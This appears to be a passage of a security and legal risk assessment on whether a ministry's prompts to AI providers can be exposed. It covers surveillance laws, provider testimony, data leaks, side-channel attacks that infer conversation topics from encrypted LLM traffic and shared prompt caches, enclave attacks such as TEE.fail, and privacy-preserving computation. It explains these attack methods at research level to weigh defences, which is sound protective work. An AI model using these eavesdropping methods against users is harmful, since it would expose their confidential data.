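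A sunset clause automatically repealed Section 702 on 12 June 2026. As of the end of the year, approvals that were already in force remain valid until they run out. The special court reportedly granted the latest one in March, and Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, gives its end date as 17 March 2027. Companies must still comply until then, and they keep their legal protection for doing so.

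Leading Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew the law before the new Congress meets in January. Senator Ron Wyden and privacy groups want major reforms first, above all a warrant requirement. The version that the Congressional Research Service describes would apply when officials search the collected data for information about Americans, so it would not protect foreign users such as a hospital in Lyon.

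If Congress does not renew the law, agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. That would give real protection to a private hospital or bank, but much less to a ministry, because FISA counts foreign governments and their components as foreign powers. Executive Order 12333 would also still authorise agencies to gather intelligence abroad by their own technical means, including in bulk. In June, two senior Republican senators urged the administration to draft a further executive order, if necessary, to cover the gap.

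### China's National Intelligence Law

China's 2017 law sets out much less procedure. Article 7 obliges organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 10 lets the intelligence services use the necessary means inside and outside the country, and Article 14 lets them demand assistance from organisations and citizens. The law does not provide for a judge to approve such demands beforehand or for a special court where companies can contest them.

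Richard recounts that a French Senate inquiry into TikTok concluded that Articles 7 and 10 of China's National Intelligence Law give reason to fear that Chinese companies pass foreigners' personal data to the intelligence services. The inquiry inferred this from the law's text, and the phrase "in accordance with the law" makes it debatable how far the duty to assist extends. No public case shows Chinese intelligence obtaining a foreign customer's prompts from an AI company, but this is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, since the law requires silence and China publishes no counts of such demands. A ministry that uses a Chinese provider should assume that the provider could not refuse one.

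Other states can demand data too. Richard also lists India's data protection act of 2023, which can require companies to give personal data to the state without the consent of the people concerned. Within the EU, the e-evidence regulation lets an authority in one member state order a cloud provider in another to preserve or produce evidence wherever the data is, so German prosecutors can send such an order to a French provider. American warrants are unusual mainly because the companies that have to obey them hold so much of the world's data.

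### What the published counts can show

A French parliamentary inquiry questioned Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS) under oath on 13 May 2026 about what data they had handed over. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026), Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, said that the company had never disclosed data from a European public administration and that there had been one case involving private companies in three years. Arnaud David of AWS said that no request, including those under a secrecy order, had led his company to give the American government data belonging to businesses or governments outside the United States.

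De Bilbao also said that Microsoft challenges every demand in court and had once won a case over a FISA order. These sworn statements about specific facts are evidence against the idea that American agencies routinely collect European ministries' files from cloud companies with a warrant. Microsoft's one private case seems to conflict with its June 2025 testimony that no European company had been affected in recent years. The case may have come later, or the two witnesses may have counted differently.

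The answers reveal much less about intelligence requests. Google's representative said that American law does not let the company publish exact FISA figures. Its transparency report gives a range of 0 to 500, and its French staff know nothing more precise. The inquiry's chairman, Philippe Latombe, asked how the other companies could then give exact counts when some requests are secret. He added that the laws would serve no purpose if the numbers were that low. His suspicion is reasonable. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that Section 702 surveillance collects the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners each year. Part of the gap between that number and the companies' figures has a less sinister explanation, because many of these foreigners may use personal accounts, which figures for business and government customers leave out. Those figures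 would also miss an official who pastes a case file into a private chatbot account.

The inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, asked whether a provider must hand over data once an American judge has confirmed an order and the provider has exhausted its appeals. De Bilbao spoke of court challenges, past practice and technical obstacles, and offered a written answer. David called the question hypothetical and argued that a company can only produce data it can reach. He said that technology built into AWS's servers prevents the company from reaching its customers' data. Only Google's representative said plainly that his company complies with judges, whether French, German or American. Chatelain took the other answers to mean that a provider would have to hand over the data.

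The largest figure given at the hearing was for requests from French authorities. Google receives nearly 15,000 of these a year and answers about 80% of them. It said the rest fail because the content has disappeared, the account is closed or the request contains a mistake. The figures cover all kinds of requests, so they are weak evidence about access to AI prompts. They do suggest that a newspaper's or hospital's own government is often the state most likely to demand its data.

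### The EU-US data framework in court

European companies may send personal data to certified American firms under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework of July 2023. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the framework's two predecessors, in 2015 and 2020. In the 2020 judgment, it found that American intelligence collection was disproportionate and that Europeans had no adequate way to contest it.

Latombe, the chairman of the French inquiry, challenged the third arrangement. The EU's General Court, which sits below the Court of Justice, dismissed his case in September 2025. It accepted that the American safeguards, including a new body to review complaints from Europeans, were adequate. However, it assessed the situation in 2023, so the judgment does not cover later changes in American oversight. At the end of October 2025, Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice, which had rejected both earlier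 arrangements.

The 2025 judgment, which supporters of American clouds cite as an answer to fears about surveillance, is an answer only for lawful transfers of personal data. The framework doesn't protect documents that contain no personal data, such as a draft negotiating position or a list of vaccine stocks. A victory for Latombe would remove one legal basis for sending data to companies that American agencies can compel, but it wouldn't reduce the agencies' powers.

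### Exposures that did happen

The clearest public case of exposed AI prompts came in January 2025, when researchers at the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database on the open internet without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats in readable form, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. Anyone who found it could have read the logs and taken control of the database. Wiz said it looked only far enough to establish the problem, and DeepSeek closed the database soon after the researchers reported it. It is not known whether anyone else had copied the chats.

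DeepSeek also sent data to other companies on purpose. South Korea's data protection regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, reported in April 2025 that DeepSeek had transferred personal data to firms in China and the United States without users' consent. It had also sent the text of prompts to Volcano Engine, a cloud company owned by ByteDance. DeepSeek said it used Volcano Engine to improve security and the user interface. It stopped sending the prompts on 10 April, and the regulator told it to have those already sent destroyed. The regulator did not report that any of the data had reached the Chinese state, although Volcano Engine has the same duties as DeepSeek under the National Intelligence Law.

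Customer data can also leak from a provider's suppliers. In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had broken into Mixpanel, a company that analysed how customers used the website for OpenAI's programming interface. The attacker exported a dataset that included some customers' names and email addresses. OpenAI said that nobody had breached its own systems and that the attacker had not obtained chats, prompts, passwords or payment details. It stopped using Mixpanel after the incident. On OpenAI's account, such an incident would not have exposed the ministry's files, but it might have exposed a list of the officials with accounts. An attacker could use that list to send those officials links to a convincing fake login page.

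Intruders can bypass the provider by stealing the ministry's API key, a long password that its software uses to identify itself to the AI service. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes such keys as a main target of state-sponsored credential theft, and names Silk Typhoon and Salt Typhoon among the hacking groups that have used machine credentials for espionage. Its examples concern critical infrastructure in general and do not show anyone stealing prompts from an AI provider. What a stolen key would reveal depends on the service. If the provider stores uploaded files or earlier conversations for the customer's programs, the key may give access to those as well. The attack tree therefore needs a leaf under data leakage for theft from the ministry, which neither a domestic provider nor a better contract would prevent.

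## What can be inferred from encrypted traffic and shared servers

An observer without a stolen key, a court order or access to the provider's logs can still learn something about what the ministry asks. Information leaks through network traffic and through the machines the ministry shares with other customers. Both leaks are side effects of engineering that makes the service fast and cheap.

### Why streamed answers leak

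Encryption hides what a message contains but hardly changes its length. With the ciphers that most web traffic uses, the encrypted message is as long as the original plus a small constant. This matters little when the official uploads forty case files at once, but it matters more for the model's answer. The model produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and most services send each token, or a small group, as soon as it is ready. The official can start reading immediately, but the observer gets hundreds of small packets, each with its own size and arrival time. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic*, a 2026 theory paper, treats such leaks as by-products of efficient transmission rather than defects in the encryption, so a stronger cipher would not help.

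Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, used packet sizes to work out the length of each token in an assistant's answer. Many sentences can fit the same lengths. For example, there are nearly 800,000 ways to complete "She has a ___ and a ___" with a four-letter noun and a five-letter noun. The researchers therefore trained a language model to reconstruct sentences from token lengths, using sample answers from the assistant they were attacking, whose stock phrases made guessing easier. They accurately reconstructed 27% of the answers and inferred the topic of 53%, though the second figure fell to 28% for topics missing from the training data.

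The observer needed only access to the network path, such as through the victim's local network or internet provider, and sample answers, which anyone with an ordinary account can collect. Weiss and colleagues alerted vendors in February 2024. Most patched their systems within a month, but four, including Anthropic and Perplexity, did not reply. Cloudflare added padding, which is filler of random length that disguises the size of each token.

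### Whisper Leak

An observer who only wants to know the topic of a conversation does not need to reconstruct it. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) assumes an adversary who wants to identify conversations on one sensitive subject and can record encrypted traffic but not decrypt or alter it. This could be an internet provider, a government agency or someone on the same café Wi-Fi.

The two Microsoft researchers chose the legality of money laundering as their test topic. They had a language model write 100 versions of the question and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models, from providers including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba. They also sent up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, mixed in with the others. They inserted extra spaces at random so that no provider could speed up a reply by recognising a repeated prompt. For every answer, they recorded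 the sizes of the encrypted chunks and the time between them.

They then trained three kinds of classifier to tell the two groups apart: LightGBM, which combines many decision trees; an LSTM, which is a neural network for sequences; and BERT, a small language model they adapted to read packet sizes and gaps instead of words. They held back 20 of the 100 phrasings for testing.

The precision of such a classifier is the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic, and its recall is the share of conversations on the topic that it flags. A stricter threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. McDonald and Bar Or used the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines the results at all thresholds into one score. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and random guessing would have scored about 50% here.

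The best classifier scored 98% or more for 13 of the 28 models and between 71% and 98% for the rest. (The paper's text counts 17 models above 98%, but its detailed results do not support this.) Most of the signal came from packet sizes. For Mistral Large, sizes alone gave a score of 100%, and timing alone 64%. Scores were 82% to 84% for Google's models, which sent roughly 18 to 56 tokens at a time. They were lower still for Amazon's models, even though these sent only one or two tokens at a time, so group size can't fully explain the lower scores.

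The experiment was narrower than the word "topic" suggests. Most of the 100 phrasings ask whether money laundering is illegal, and the answers presumably resemble one another. A ministry's work on an outbreak would produce far more varied answers. However, the researchers tested only single questions, and a long conversation gives an observer more data. Their classifiers also kept improving with more training data.

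### Why a rare topic is hard to flag

Nearly half of the test conversations were about money laundering, whereas on a real network hardly any would be. McDonald and Bar Or therefore calculated what precision would be if there were 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the topic. The calculated precision was 100% at 20% recall for 17 models, and it stayed at 100% at 50% recall for eight of them. These figures are projections from the laboratory test, and nobody recorded traffic with that mixture.

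The 10,000-to-1 ratio is demanding. For example, suppose an observer records 1,000,000 unrelated conversations and 100 on the topic, and the classifier catches half of the 100.

| Unrelated conversations wrongly flagged | Wrong flags | Correct flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 4.8% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 50 | 98% |

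If a classifier wrongly flagged one in a thousand unrelated conversations, more than 95% of its flags would be false. For half its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only one in 20,000.

The Whisper Leak test was too small to show a false-alarm rate under 1 in 20,000, which would take about 60,000 unrelated conversations without one mistake. The paper's projections imply that each test set had about 2,340. With no false alarms among them, the projected precision is 100%. With one, it drops to 10.5% at 50% recall, the figure the paper gives for four of the models. Zero false alarms in 2,340 conversations is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as about 1 in 780, at which precision would be below 4%. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading. Microsoft repeats that caveat in its public account, but also tells readers that nearly every flagged conversation would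 be on the sensitive topic, which is a more confident claim than the data support.

The rarity of a topic protects the general public much better than it protects the ministry. If an observer watches only the ministry's epidemic unit, one conversation in ten might concern an outbreak, or 100 out of 1,000. The classifier that wrongly flags one conversation in a thousand would correctly flag 50 of these 100 and wrongly flag about one of the other 900, so its precision would be 98%. It could therefore work well against a few known offices, even though it is nearly useless for searching a whole country. An observer can also wait for several flags from the same office before drawing a conclusion.

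### What padding and batching leave

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025, and all their main results predate the fixes. OpenAI and xAI acted in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI, and later Microsoft, added random text of varying length to each chunk of a streamed answer, and Mistral did something similar. Other providers declined to make changes, and several never replied.

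Padding reduces the leak but does not eliminate it. It lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9% on the version of GPT-4o mini that Microsoft hosts. The researchers also simulated two other defences on OpenAI's own version. Sending tokens in batches of five lowered the score from 98.2% to 94.8%. Injecting fake packets lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3%, but typically doubles or triples the traffic. These defences were unusually ineffective on GPT-4o mini. For most of the other models tested, batches of five or more tokens removed most of the risk.

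Microsoft considers the remaining leak in its service too small to be a practical risk. This is plausible for mass surveillance, because even before any fix, the same Microsoft-hosted model scored 93.4% in the main test but had a projected precision of only 2.3% at 10% recall. A score of 93% may still be good enough for an observer who watches one epidemic unit.

The ministry may also lack the protection its provider offers. OpenAI's *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, a documentation page for programmers, explains that padding is on by default but customers can switch it off to save bandwidth if they trust the network. A developer could do this without the ministry's knowledge.

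An application can also undo the provider's protection. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *NetEcho*, compared seven common ways of delivering AI answers and found full protection only in the chatbots that large vendors such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run themselves. Many other applications receive grouped or padded text from the provider, then pass it on to the user's screen token by token. In a test with ten medical topics, a classifier identified the right topic 73% of the time from the encrypted traffic of OpenAI's programming interface, but 92% of the time from that of a chatbot the researchers built on an OpenAI model. An observer inside the ministry's own network might therefore be able to infer more than an observer on the international link.

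Zhang and colleagues also reconstructed whole conversations, including the prompts, and reported recovering about 70% of the information in them. That figure measures similarity to the original text, not the share of words recovered. Conditions also favoured the attacker, who had thousands of sample conversations from the same application and targeted prompts built from structured medical and legal datasets. Free-form questions about forty case files would be harder to recover.

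Turning streaming off is a simple remedy for much of the ministry's work. If the provider sends the whole summary at once, the observer sees its total length and how long it took, but not the sequence of token lengths. The official has to wait for the complete text, which is tolerable for a summary but more annoying in a chat. Microsoft also suggests using a virtual private network (VPN). This makes the service harder to identify, but researchers have long been able to recognise websites through VPNs by their packet patterns.

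The strongest traffic results of 2026 concern agents, AI programs that carry out a task through many successive requests. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) identified which of ten kinds of task, including clinical reasoning, a team of agents was working on with up to 90.7% accuracy. The task remained detectable when the observer saw only one agent's traffic. For ordinary prompts, they picked the right category out of six 76.7% of the time, against 17% for guessing. These figures are for models on the researchers' own server, and the classifier only ever had to choose among the listed options. The 60,000 ordinary interactions came from only 60 different prompts. According to *Detecting Shadow AI*, a November 2026 paper on finding unapproved agents in companies, such an observer would in practice need a place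 on the path to record traffic and a separately trained classifier for each agent and provider.

### Timing from speculative decoding

Padding disguises packet sizes but not the intervals between packets, which depend partly on the content because of speculative decoding and similar techniques for speeding up text generation. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once, which takes much less time than generating them one by one. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects and continues from there. Predictable text therefore comes out in quick bursts and difficult text more slowly.

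Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, found that the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo answered easy requests twice as fast as hard ones. As in Whisper Leak, a passive observer must be on the network path and able to query the same model beforehand. On open-source systems, such an observer could tell medical from programming conversations with 89.5% to 99.8% accuracy. The researchers could also infer the topic or language of ChatGPT conversations. They recovered exact details, such as phone numbers, only on open-source systems and only when the attacker controlled part of the prompt.

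Timing patterns can go out of date. An attack on GPT-3.5 worked for about a month, then suddenly did no better than guessing, presumably because OpenAI had changed how it ran the model. The attack on Claude kept working throughout the month. It initially succeeded only 60% of the time because Anthropic's server sometimes put several tokens into one packet, but once Carlini and Nasr used packet sizes to count the tokens, they could tell two known prompts apart every time. Padding should make that correction harder, so it gives some indirect protection against timing attacks. None of the fixes that providers announced in 2025 sends packets at a constant rate, which would protect much better but slow the answers down.

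Later work inferred prompts from the number of draft tokens that the large model accepts at each step. Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* reproduces the results of *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, in which an observer tried to identify which of 50 known prompts a user had sent. Accuracy ranged from 78% to 100% across four versions of speculative decoding. When the model's answers were more random, it ranged from 24% to nearly 100%, compared with 2% for guessing. Reading an unknown prompt would be much harder than picking one out of 50. The paper's proposed defences include padding and grouping the tokens from each step.

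### Shared prompt caches

Another customer of the same service can sometimes learn about the ministry's prompts without seeing its traffic. A model computes intermediate values for every token in a prompt before it answers. Providers cache these values for a while and reuse them when another prompt begins with the same text. The first word of the answer then usually arrives sooner, and the provider may charge less. If customers share a cache, one of them can submit a text and tell from the delay, or from the number of cached tokens in the usage report, whether someone else submitted it recently.

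Most providers now keep separate caches for each account or organisation, according to *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026). In tests in late 2025, OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks kept direct customers' caches separate. The separation failed when the same requests went through OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards requests to many providers under its own credentials. Each provider therefore treats all OpenRouter users as one customer. Groq then served all of the test attacker's probes using cached text that a different account had sent, and OpenAI did so for 4.8% of probes. When users supplied their own provider keys, the caches were separate again.

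In August 2026, Sun, Cai and colleagues found that accounts could detect each other's cached prompts on 12 of the 28 OpenRouter model listings they tested (*KeyPooling*). None of the five open-source gateway programs they examined gave each customer a separate provider credential by default. A local firm that resells an American model to several ministries could therefore create this leak in its own software, even if the American provider does everything right.

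The attacker can learn only a limited amount, because their text must match the cached text exactly from the first token, often for at least 1,024 tokens. Someone who already has the ministry's standard instructions could confirm that they are in use, and someone with a copy of a confidential report might discover that an official is having it summarised. The cache does not show which customer sent the text. In principle, the attacker can also guess an unknown continuation one token at a time. Sun and colleagues did this for eight tokens on one commercial route, but they had planted the text themselves and it had only 65,536 possible values. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) adds that the strength of the timing signal depends on the length of the shared text, model size, system load and hardware.

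The obvious fix is to give every customer a separate cache, but *Mirage* (2026) notes that this penalises harmless customers who use the same public templates, because the provider has to recompute text it could have reused. Sun and colleagues estimate that sharing the cache for public instructions and separating it by customer for everything after that would raise costs by only 1.7% to 2.5%. Fahey reported the problem to OpenRouter in November 2025, but it persisted on many routes in the later tests. The ministry can avoid the problem by contracting with the provider directly or by insisting on its own key.

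Customers also share processors. *Researchers Use Remote Spectre Attack to Leak JWT From Cloudflare Worker* (Jungco, August 2026) reports that researchers extracted a secret login token from one program on Cloudflare's live servers by running another program on the same machine. They controlled both programs and had planted the secret, and Cloudflare has since mitigated the attack. At the top speed of 12 bits per second, stealing a 256-bit key would take about 21 seconds, and stealing 400 kilobytes of case files would take about three days. The attack concerned shared processors in general and did not target an AI service. Unlike some attacks on protected hardware, it needed no physical access to the machine.

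### Who could use these leaks

A state that already records traffic on its networks is best placed to draw inferences from packet sizes and timing. It can buy accounts on the AI service to train its classifiers, and can concentrate on the addresses of a few ministries. It may be a neighbour through which the cables run, or the dependent state itself, watching its own hospitals and newspapers. The host state has less reason to analyse traffic, because a legal order for stored prompts would give it the full text. It has more reason to do so when the provider keeps no logs, because it can still record packets on the network.

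Criminals would find it harder to profit from knowing the topic of a conversation, unless they are already targeting a particular victim. Cache attacks suit other adversaries, such as a competitor or a foreign intelligence service that already has part of the text and can open an account with the same gateway.

The ministry's attack tree gives traffic analysis a probability of only 1.0% a year, partly because it assumes a 10% chance that exposing the topic alone does harm. That 10% is too low for an epidemic unit during an outbreak the government has not yet announced, when the topic itself is secret. At 80%, the branch would rise to 8% a year and become the tree's most likely route to a data leak.

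None of these studies documents an attack on a real user. The researchers used their own accounts, conversations and planted secrets, and Microsoft mentions no known victim of Whisper Leak. Someone who only records packets leaves no trace that the ministry or the provider could find, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that intelligence services don't do this. A cache attack leaves traces because the attacker has to send requests through an account. A gateway that keeps records could flag unusual series of nearly identical prompts.

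## Ways to keep the provider from reading the data

A court order or a break-in at the provider would yield much less if the provider could not read the ministry's prompts. Ordinary encryption doesn't prevent the provider from reading them, because the model has to work on readable text. Encryption keys held by the customer protect stored files and logs, which the ministry can make unreadable by withdrawing its key. But whenever the model uses a file, the provider's software still needs the key or the decrypted text.

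OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a service that the company previewed in August 2026. Its storage, which was still in development, is encrypted with keys that only the customer controls. Automated systems still scan the content for misuse that shows only across many requests, and they report just the category and severity of a suspected problem to OpenAI's staff. This should keep a curious employee from reading the data, but OpenAI's software can still read it, and OpenAI decides what that software does.

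### Confidential computing

In confidential computing, the model works on readable text inside a hardware-protected area called a trusted execution environment, or enclave. According to the *Confidential Computing Primer* from Cohere, a Canadian AI company, the processor encrypts the enclave's memory with keys it generates itself and never reveals to software. An administrator who copies the memory gets only ciphertext. Intel and AMD build this into their server processors, and NVIDIA has extended it to its AI accelerators.

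The ministry can't see from outside whether an enclave exists, so it needs proof before it sends anything. The procedure for obtaining that proof is called attestation. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes it for the company's own encrypted service:

1. When the machine starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint, or measurement, of the firmware, operating system and AI software that it loads. Any change to the software changes the fingerprint.
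2. The enclave generates two keys. The public key can only encrypt, and the private key, which decrypts, never leaves the enclave.
3. The processor signs a statement containing the fingerprint and the public key, using a secret that its manufacturer built into the chip. The accelerator provides signed evidence of its own.
4. A program on the customer's side checks that the signatures are genuine and the fingerprint is on an approved list. Depending on the processor, it relies on an online service run by NVIDIA or Intel for part of this check.
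5. If everything matches, the program encrypts the prompt with the public key. Only the enclave can decrypt it, and the enclave encrypts the answer before sending it back.

In some systems, the customer's encrypted files are already in the cloud, and a key server releases the decryption key only to an enclave that has passed the check.

Attestation proves which software is running, but that software may still be harmful. Any software inside the enclave can read the prompt, and NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists logging by the application among the dangers its technology does not prevent. Cohere therefore publishes its source code so that outsiders can rebuild the software and compare fingerprints. If a provider keeps its software secret, customers can get its fingerprint but cannot examine the software.

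Published code also makes a secret government order harder to carry out. If the host state made Cohere add a logging function, the fingerprint would change and the ministry's program would not connect until someone approved the new version. Cohere enters its approved versions in a public log. However, a ministry that accepts every new version automatically depends on others to read the code.

### What was on offer in 2026, and at what speed

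Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for its phones and computers. In June 2026 it extended the system from its own data centres to Google Cloud, using Intel processors and NVIDIA accelerators. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to publish all the software for inspection and keep a tamper-evident register of the machines. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer. The system serves only Apple's own features, so a ministry can't use it for its case files, but it is a model for what a ministry might demand.

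Google also rents out confidential machines on which customers can run a model of their choice. In *Verifiable, private AI*, Lugani and Narjala (2026) announced a preview of such machines with NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, along with free software that keeps prompts encrypted until they reach the enclave. Cohere offers its own models in enclaves in the United States, with some service in the EU and Canada.

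The companies with the strongest models are less far along. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes the technique as something the company is researching and building. One obstacle is abuse detection, which is why Anthropic keeps prompts for its Fable models. A filter could run inside the enclave, but customers would then have to know what it sends outside the enclave. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali calls such designs an open area and lists appeals and software updates among the unsolved problems. A ministry that insists on an enclave may therefore have to do without the strongest models.

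Speed is no longer a good reason to refuse confidential computing. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same work on the same B200 machine with the protection on and off. With it on, a well-configured service lost about 1% to 3% of its throughput, while standard software lost 30% to 40%. Both work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, but they explain the cause of the slowdown. The accelerator computes as fast as before, but each command it receives takes about 12 microseconds longer. A test program that sent 181 commands at every step took 6.4 milliseconds per step instead of 2.6. When the program bundled the commands, the protection added only 4% to the time per step. On the older H100 accelerator, *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured losses of 4% to 8%.

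### Attacks on the hardware

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on the enclaves of current Intel and AMD server processors. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that sits between a memory module and its slot and records the encrypted data passing through. The researchers built it from second-hand parts for under $1,000. The attack works because these processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory address to the same ciphertext, so repeated patterns reveal secrets.

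The researchers extracted the key that a fully updated Intel machine uses to sign its statements, which let them sign false statements for a machine with no protection. They also passed off another computer's NVIDIA evidence as their own and ran AI software outside any enclave while still passing the check. A ministry deceived in this way would encrypt its case files and send them to a machine whose operator could read them.

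The attacker needs physical access to the machine and control of its operating system. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that the technology is not designed to withstand such physical attacks. AMD takes the same position and plans no mitigations. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that a firmware update cannot repair the memory encryption in existing processors. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that machines in guarded data centres are harder to attack this way.

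The ministry wants the enclave to protect its data from the operator, who employs the guards and administers the operating system, so the guards are reassuring only if the attacker is an outsider. A cloud company acting under its government's order would have all the access that TEE.fail requires. It would still have to send technicians to particular machines, which is harder to do secretly and at scale than copying a log.

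Some attacks do not require a technician. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) extracted a root secret from AMD's older EPYC Milan processors using software alone. The ministry should therefore specify in its contracts which processor generations it accepts, rather than only requiring that the service be "confidential".

### Trust in the chip maker

An enclave replaces trust in the provider with trust in the companies that make the chips and sign the evidence. Their work is difficult to check. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study by IBM researchers, describes NVIDIA's system, for example, as proprietary, highly complex and hard to inspect. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American, so a ministry that uses an American provider still depends on companies under a single host state's law. Apple requires evidence from at least two independent vendors for its most sensitive components.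 This helps if one vendor is compromised, but Apple, Google, Intel and NVIDIA are all subject to US law. No public case shows a chip maker signing false evidence for a government.

The same hardware can protect data better when a different provider runs it. If a domestic company operates the enclave, the American government would need both the chip maker's help and access to the domestic company's machines. A Chinese provider using American chips would also split the necessary access between two rival states, but one using Chinese chips would not.

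Suppose that, in the ministry's attack tree, an enclave without readable logs lowers the chance that a data order finds anything from 80% to 10%, and the chance of a theft from 2% to 0.5%. The yearly probability of a leak then falls from 6.9% to 2.0%, and half of the remaining risk comes from traffic analysis. Cohere's *Security Model* acknowledges that an observer can still see the timing and size of messages, and that the operator can stop the service at any time. Attestation adds a leaf to the loss-of-service branch, because the ministry's program won't connect if it can't get an answer from NVIDIA's or Intel's checking service.

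### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption removes the need to trust the chip maker, because the server never decrypts the prompt. Suppose the ministry wants to add 3 and 5 without revealing them. It multiplies both by a secret number, 7, and sends 21 and 35. The server returns the sum, 56, and the ministry divides it by 7 to get 8. This toy code is easy to break. Real schemes hide the numbers in random noise and also allow multiplication.

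A language model consists mostly of additions and multiplications, and researchers replace its other functions with approximations built from the same two operations. These approximations seem to do little harm; *MOAI* (2026) found a negligible effect on the accuracy of Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. But every multiplication uses up some of the encrypted number's capacity for further computation. The server has to restore that capacity repeatedly with an operation called bootstrapping, which takes about 0.37 seconds on an H100.

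| Task | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B reads 128 encrypted tokens | One H100 | 94.5 seconds |
| The same | Eight H100s | 25.3 seconds |
| GPT-2 small reads an encrypted prompt | One H100 | 4,630 seconds |
| GPT-2 small writes one encrypted token | One H100 | 544 seconds |
| A test program imitates one step of an ordinary 36-layer model | One B200 | 0.0025 seconds |

The Llama figures come from *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published in November. Progress is fast: two months earlier, the open-source system Themis (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took 366 seconds to process the same number of tokens on one H100. But both papers measured only how long the model takes to read a prompt. In *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026), the server also wrote text, without any help from the customer. At that speed, a 300-token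 summary would take nearly two days, and the model used, GPT-2 small from 2019, could not write a useful one.

The last row of the table shows Asad and Grunseid's test program running without confidential computing. Compared with that program, encrypted reading is tens of thousands of times slower and encrypted writing about 200,000 times slower. The comparison is rough because the program ran on a newer chip and was not a real model. Kanpak and Unat's system is probably much slower than the best achievable, because *TurboFHE* reads with a much larger model in a fraction of the time. Even if their system were a hundred times faster, it would still take several seconds per token.

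Homomorphic encryption is already usable for sorting texts into categories. BERT-Base, an older model suited to this work, takes 15 seconds per text on one H100 GPU with *TurboFHE*. But BERT-Base is small enough that the ministry could run it on an ordinary office computer and would not need to encrypt the texts.

Secure multiparty computation divides the data among several servers. To hide the number 12, the ministry can give one server 47 and another 65. These shares add up to 112, and everyone has agreed to ignore the hundreds, which leaves 12. Each share on its own is a random number. To add hidden numbers, each server can add its own shares without contacting the others. To multiply them, the servers must exchange messages, and a language model requires a great many multiplications.

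This is faster than homomorphic encryption but still slow. PermLLM, a 2024 system listed in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (2026), takes about three seconds per token over a long-distance connection, more than a thousand times the yardstick. Adding servers slows it further. In *Federated Inference* (2026), going from two to five parties raised the time for very small models from under a second to several seconds, excluding network delay.

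The protection also fails if the servers pool their shares. Two American cloud companies would be a poor choice, since the US government could order both to hand over their shares. A ministry would do better with one server abroad and one under its own country's law.

### Removing details before sending

Masking is the cheapest remedy and works with any provider. Software on the ministry's side replaces names, addresses and patient numbers before the prompt goes to the provider. The remaining details can still identify people when combined. *SurrogateShield* (2026) cites the finding that postcode, date of birth and gender together single out 87% of Americans.

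AI agents that can search the web have made such combinations easier to exploit. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) tested whether three models could identify people from texts anonymised by various methods. Across all the methods, GPT-5.4-mini identified the person in 22.5% of cases, GPT-5.1 in 15.9% and Gemini 3 Flash in 11.8%. At the highest of these rates, nine of the forty patients in the outbreak files would be identified. Case files differ from the test texts, and details such as a rare disease or a small village could raise the figure. None of the three was among the strongest models available by the end of 2026.

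*SurrogateShield* replaces details with realistic stand-ins, such as another plausible name, instead of blanks. In a trial with 100 messages, a Claude model told to recover the originals recovered none, which is compatible with a true recovery rate of up to about 3%. The trial tested only whether the model could undo the replacements, whereas an agent with web search works from the details the software left unchanged.

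Stronger masking makes the text less useful. One method, DP-MLM, randomly replaces individual words. In the tests with web-searching agents, it protected people best at its strictest settings, but the resulting text was hard for a human to read. At milder settings, the attackers could again exploit the information that remained.

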